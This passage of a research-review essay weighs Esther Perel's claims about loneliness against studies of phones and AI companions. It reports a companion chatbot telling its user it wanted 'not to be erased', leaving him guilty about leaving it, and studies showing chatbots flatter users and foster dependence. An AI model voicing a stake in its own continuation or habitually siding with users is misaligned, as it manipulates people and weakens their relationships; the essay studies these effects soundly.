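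But Astrid, unlike a doll, could ask the man to keep it. When he asked how it would react if he met someone, it answered that he should have what it couldn't give him, but also said it wanted "not to be erased". Perel said this gave her chills. A child can forget a teddy bear without guilt, but this man already felt guilty about a chatbot he hadn't left. Winnicott's child also has a mother who comes back, whereas the man didn't think his family was a good source of validation, so Astrid would have to lead him to people he hadn't met yet.

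Perel told the man that somebody made money whenever he communicated with Astrid. A teddy bear is different, because its maker earns nothing more when a child hugs it. She advised him to change the program. Astrid had never encouraged him to meet people, so he should instruct it to do so, and to be pleased and curious if he found someone. He hesitated, because he wanted Astrid to be its own person. "If you don't program her, somebody else does," Perel replied. He had the skill to do it, but most people with an AI companion depend on the company that sells it. Perel later discussed the design of such systems with the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill, as announced in her newsletter *Love in the Time of AI with Kashmir Hill*.

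## Where others disagree and what studies show

### Is loneliness rising, and are phones to blame?

Perel's talk implied that people are lonelier than they used to be, partly because they are constantly connected. Sceptics doubt both claims. Even the current level of loneliness is uncertain. The World Health Organization's 2025 report on social connection estimated that loneliness affects about one in six people worldwide, while surveys mentioned in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) suggest about one in four. Small differences in a survey question can change the results a lot, so a trend is believable only if researchers have asked the same question for decades.

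The WHO also found that loneliness was about twice as common in low-income countries as in high-income ones (roughly 24% versus 11%). This is some evidence against blaming phones, since people in rich countries got smartphones earlier. But poverty and illness also make people lonely, so comparing countries can't isolate the effect of phones.

The evidence that loneliness has risen is better for young adults. In 2021, Susanne Buecker and colleagues combined 345 studies of loneliness in about 125,000 young adults between 1976 and 2019. Average loneliness rose by roughly half a standard deviation, so a typical young adult in 2019 was lonelier than about seven in ten of those in 1976. The increase was substantial but gradual, and it began decades before the smartphone, so phones may have kept it going but can't have started it. The causes Perel named in 2024, such as individualism and secularisation,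 fit the timing better.

Another finding is closer to Perel's claim about social atrophy. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) interviews Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist who found that people say about 30% fewer words than they did two decades ago. Pfeifer considers technology one of the main reasons. Speaking less would mean getting less practice at talking, but people may now type some of the missing words, and a word count can't show that anyone has become worse at conversation.

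Research on whether a visible phone makes conversation feel less intimate is mixed. In 2013, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein had pairs of strangers talk for ten minutes with either a phone or a notebook lying nearby. The pairs with the phone felt less close, although nobody touched it. Crowley and colleagues in 2018, and Linares and Sellier in 2021, could not replicate this. Phones may have become so common that people no longer notice one on a table, or the original result may have been a fluke, since the samples were small.

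People who actually look at their phones are a better match for Perel's couple at dinner. In an experiment published in 2018, Ryan Dwyer, Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn sent more than 300 people to eat out with friends or family, and randomly assigned them to leave their phones on the table or put them away. Those with phones on the table felt more distracted and, as a result, enjoyed the company somewhat less. This supports a modest version of Perel's complaint, but it doesn't show that the phones made anyone lonelier or harmed their social skills.

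Jonathan Haidt, in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, replied that most studies find small associations or none, and that unhappy teenagers may simply go online more. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Haidt answers that such averages understate the harm to girls who use social media heavily, and that studies of individuals miss what happens when a whole group of friends moves online.

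The point about groups matters for Perel too, because she is complaining about a norm. Someone who puts their phone away still eats with people who haven't. A better test would be to introduce phone-free meals across whole schools or workplaces, in random order, and check months later whether people there feel less lonely and talk more.

### Do AI companions relieve loneliness?

Rob Brooks, who thinks much of intimacy happens in the user's own mind, sees potential benefits in virtual friends for people who have few human ones. On this view, it is fair to compare a chatbot with an evening alone, because these people don't have a devoted friend available. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School became interested in the subject after talking to a companion app's makers and investors. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, he then built a caring chatbot, talked to it for 15 minutes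 a day, and was struck that it made him feel better.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues found in one experiment that chatting with a chatbot for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with another person. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the person. It barely changed among participants who watched YouTube and rose by about five points among those who did nothing. But the person was a stranger typing through a website, which is an easy form of human company to match. The groups were also small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a person.

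In a longer experiment by the same team, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. A control group that only answered the daily questions also became less lonely over the week. The researchers suggest this may be because the questions felt like someone checking in. So people felt less lonely after each day's chat, but there is little sign that the benefit built up over the week.

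Feeling heard seems to explain much of chatbots' effect on loneliness. Knowledge at Wharton describes a further experiment in which a useless bot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a warm, empathetic one had the largest. This is a problem for Perel's account of pseudo-experiences, since a good chatbot can easily make someone feel more heard than a distracted partner saying "uh-huh" does.

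The results look worse over a month. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. An early version of the paper reported small differences between these groups, but a revision found no significant ones. Allowing for how they had started, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on it emotionally.

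These results are compatible with those of De Freitas and colleagues. Someone can feel better after every chat and still be lonelier by the end of the month if the chats replace phone calls that would have led to seeing a friend. But heavy use may not have caused the loneliness. Fang and colleagues didn't assign people to heavy use, so those who were having a lonely month may just have talked to ChatGPT more.

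Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to see whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which the study measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is intuitive that loneliness leads people to use chatbots, but surprising that using them may increase loneliness. Because the analysis was exploratory, the surprising finding most needs to be replicated.

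The largest experiment supports Perel. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) randomly assigned French adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days or to carry on as usual. Osmonbekov reports a sample of 12,365. The AI group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination".

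If rumination is the cause, keeping a diary might have had the same effect, and the control group wasn't asked to keep one. The participants were also following instructions, whereas most people with an AI companion sought it out. That could matter, because *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same design as Fang and colleagues' trial. The French trial is therefore better evidence against prescribing chatbots to the public than against letting a lonely person use one.

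*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared 306 people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks with 319 who kept them. Those who gave them up became slightly less lonely by comparison and spent more time with people. They may have asked a colleague or friend questions they would otherwise have typed to an AI, which is the sort of small contact Perel thinks technology removes. However, they knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better for it.

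In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either talk to the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks, and found no overall change in their social lives. With only 183 participants, though, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the deactivation study.

Ruo-Ning Li led the experiment that UBC describes, with Dunn as senior author. It helps explain why a chatbot might comfort people without making them less lonely. The team assigned each of 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than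 Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did, but didn't reduce their loneliness any more than journaling.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but the students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li thinks that with Sam they missed having the chance "to give something back". This fits with Perel asking isolated clients whether they matter to anyone, but there are other possible explanations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the student pairs had briefly met in person beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other friends.

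Another possible explanation for the link between chatbot use and lower well-being is that users spend less time with people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and this accounted for most of the link with lower well-being. The associations were weak. Because the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced time with people or whether people who already spent less time with others turned to chatbots.

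Brooks's case is still strongest for people who have almost nobody. Dunn herself says that students have plenty of chances to meet others and that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated older people. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which loneliness fell among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot, although a pilot is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. But people in distress are more likely to seek support, so here again low well-being may have led to the use of AI companions rather than resulted from it. Researchers could settle much of this by offering an AI companion to isolated people who want one, choosing at random who gets it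 first, and checking after a year whether those people have more or less human company than the others.

### Does an agreeable machine change how people treat each other?

AI companions might make their users worse company for other people, even if they made those users happier. Turkle offers the strongest support for Perel on this point. In the December 2023 lecture reported by Harvard Gazette, she argued that people develop empathy through contact with others who have known attachment and loss, and that chatbots make them less willing to be vulnerable or to respect vulnerability in someone else. In a lecture the following March, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot*, she added that many people find pretend empathy fairly satisfying even though they know it is pretend. If she is right, reminding users that they are talking to a machine won't help much.

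The AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng argued that a machine could teach the skills that Perel fears it will weaken. Ng (2023), *Better Relationships Through AI*, describes Meeno, a mentor chatbot that his fund helped develop with Renate Nyborg, a former chief executive of Tinder. When a user asks how to end a relationship, Meeno gives advice on doing so honestly and kindly. Ng hoped that users would eventually stop needing it. He had a financial interest in the product, but he found some of the "synthetic boyfriend/girlfriend" industry deeply troubling and worried, like Perel, that artificial partners would displace real ones.

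Raquel Peel, a psychological researcher in Australia, is more positive about AI companions. After listening to Perel's session with the man and Astrid, she told the Australian Psychological Society that a relationship with an AI could be a "vital first step" for someone who needs to practise basic skills, because little is at stake. She sees people's conversations with an AI they have shaped as a dialogue with themselves, which can help them work out what they need from a partner. She thinks many young people missed the chance to learn such things during the pandemic. She would start to worry if someone stopped seeing friends and family or no longer wanted to leave home.

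Peel's view is close to Perel's own idea of a transitional object. Both depend on practice with a chatbot carrying over to people. Low stakes help someone begin but may also limit what they learn. A person can use a chatbot to rehearse asking someone on a date, but a chatbot that nearly always agrees seems less likely to teach them to accept rejection.

Chatbots do often agree with their users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

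The team then tested how such agreement affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

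People who talked to the agreeable chatbot about their own conflicts felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who got agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got criticism. One likely reason is that the agreeable replies seldom mentioned the other person's point of view. Participants still rated these replies as better, trusted the agreeable chatbot more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

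This is close to Perel's claim about friction. People are more likely to go back and apologise if they hear an objection, but they prefer not to hear one. But in one experiment the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply, and the effect on their judgement was the same. So the agreement itself causes the harm, and a friend who always agrees might do just as much damage. Chatbots are worse mainly because they agree more often and are always available. The result also supports Turkle's suspicion that knowing it is a machine offers little protection.

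The comparison with a critical chatbot makes the result harder to interpret. According to their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed that chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most friends would be. The study had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from condemnation making them contrite. A neutral group would be hard to create, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. An apology also isn't always right, since some people in real conflicts have done nothing wrong.

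Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation, whereas Perel's claim is about habits that form over years. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which reports five studies with 3,075 participants. One study lasted three weeks and used a sample representative of the US population. By the end of the three weeks, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were almost as likely to turn to it for personal advice as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions. When offered a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, rather than because they thought its advice was better.

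This is the best evidence so far for Perel's recent warning that a chatbot makes real relationships feel too difficult by comparison. It is weaker evidence for social atrophy, because someone may find friends more tiring after three weeks of flattery and still be able to disagree with them. To test for atrophy, researchers would have to watch people deal with each other. They could give some couples a flattering chatbot, some a coach like Meeno and others nothing, then wait several months and have each couple discuss something they disagree about. The partners could then say whether the conversation went better or worse than such conversations used to.
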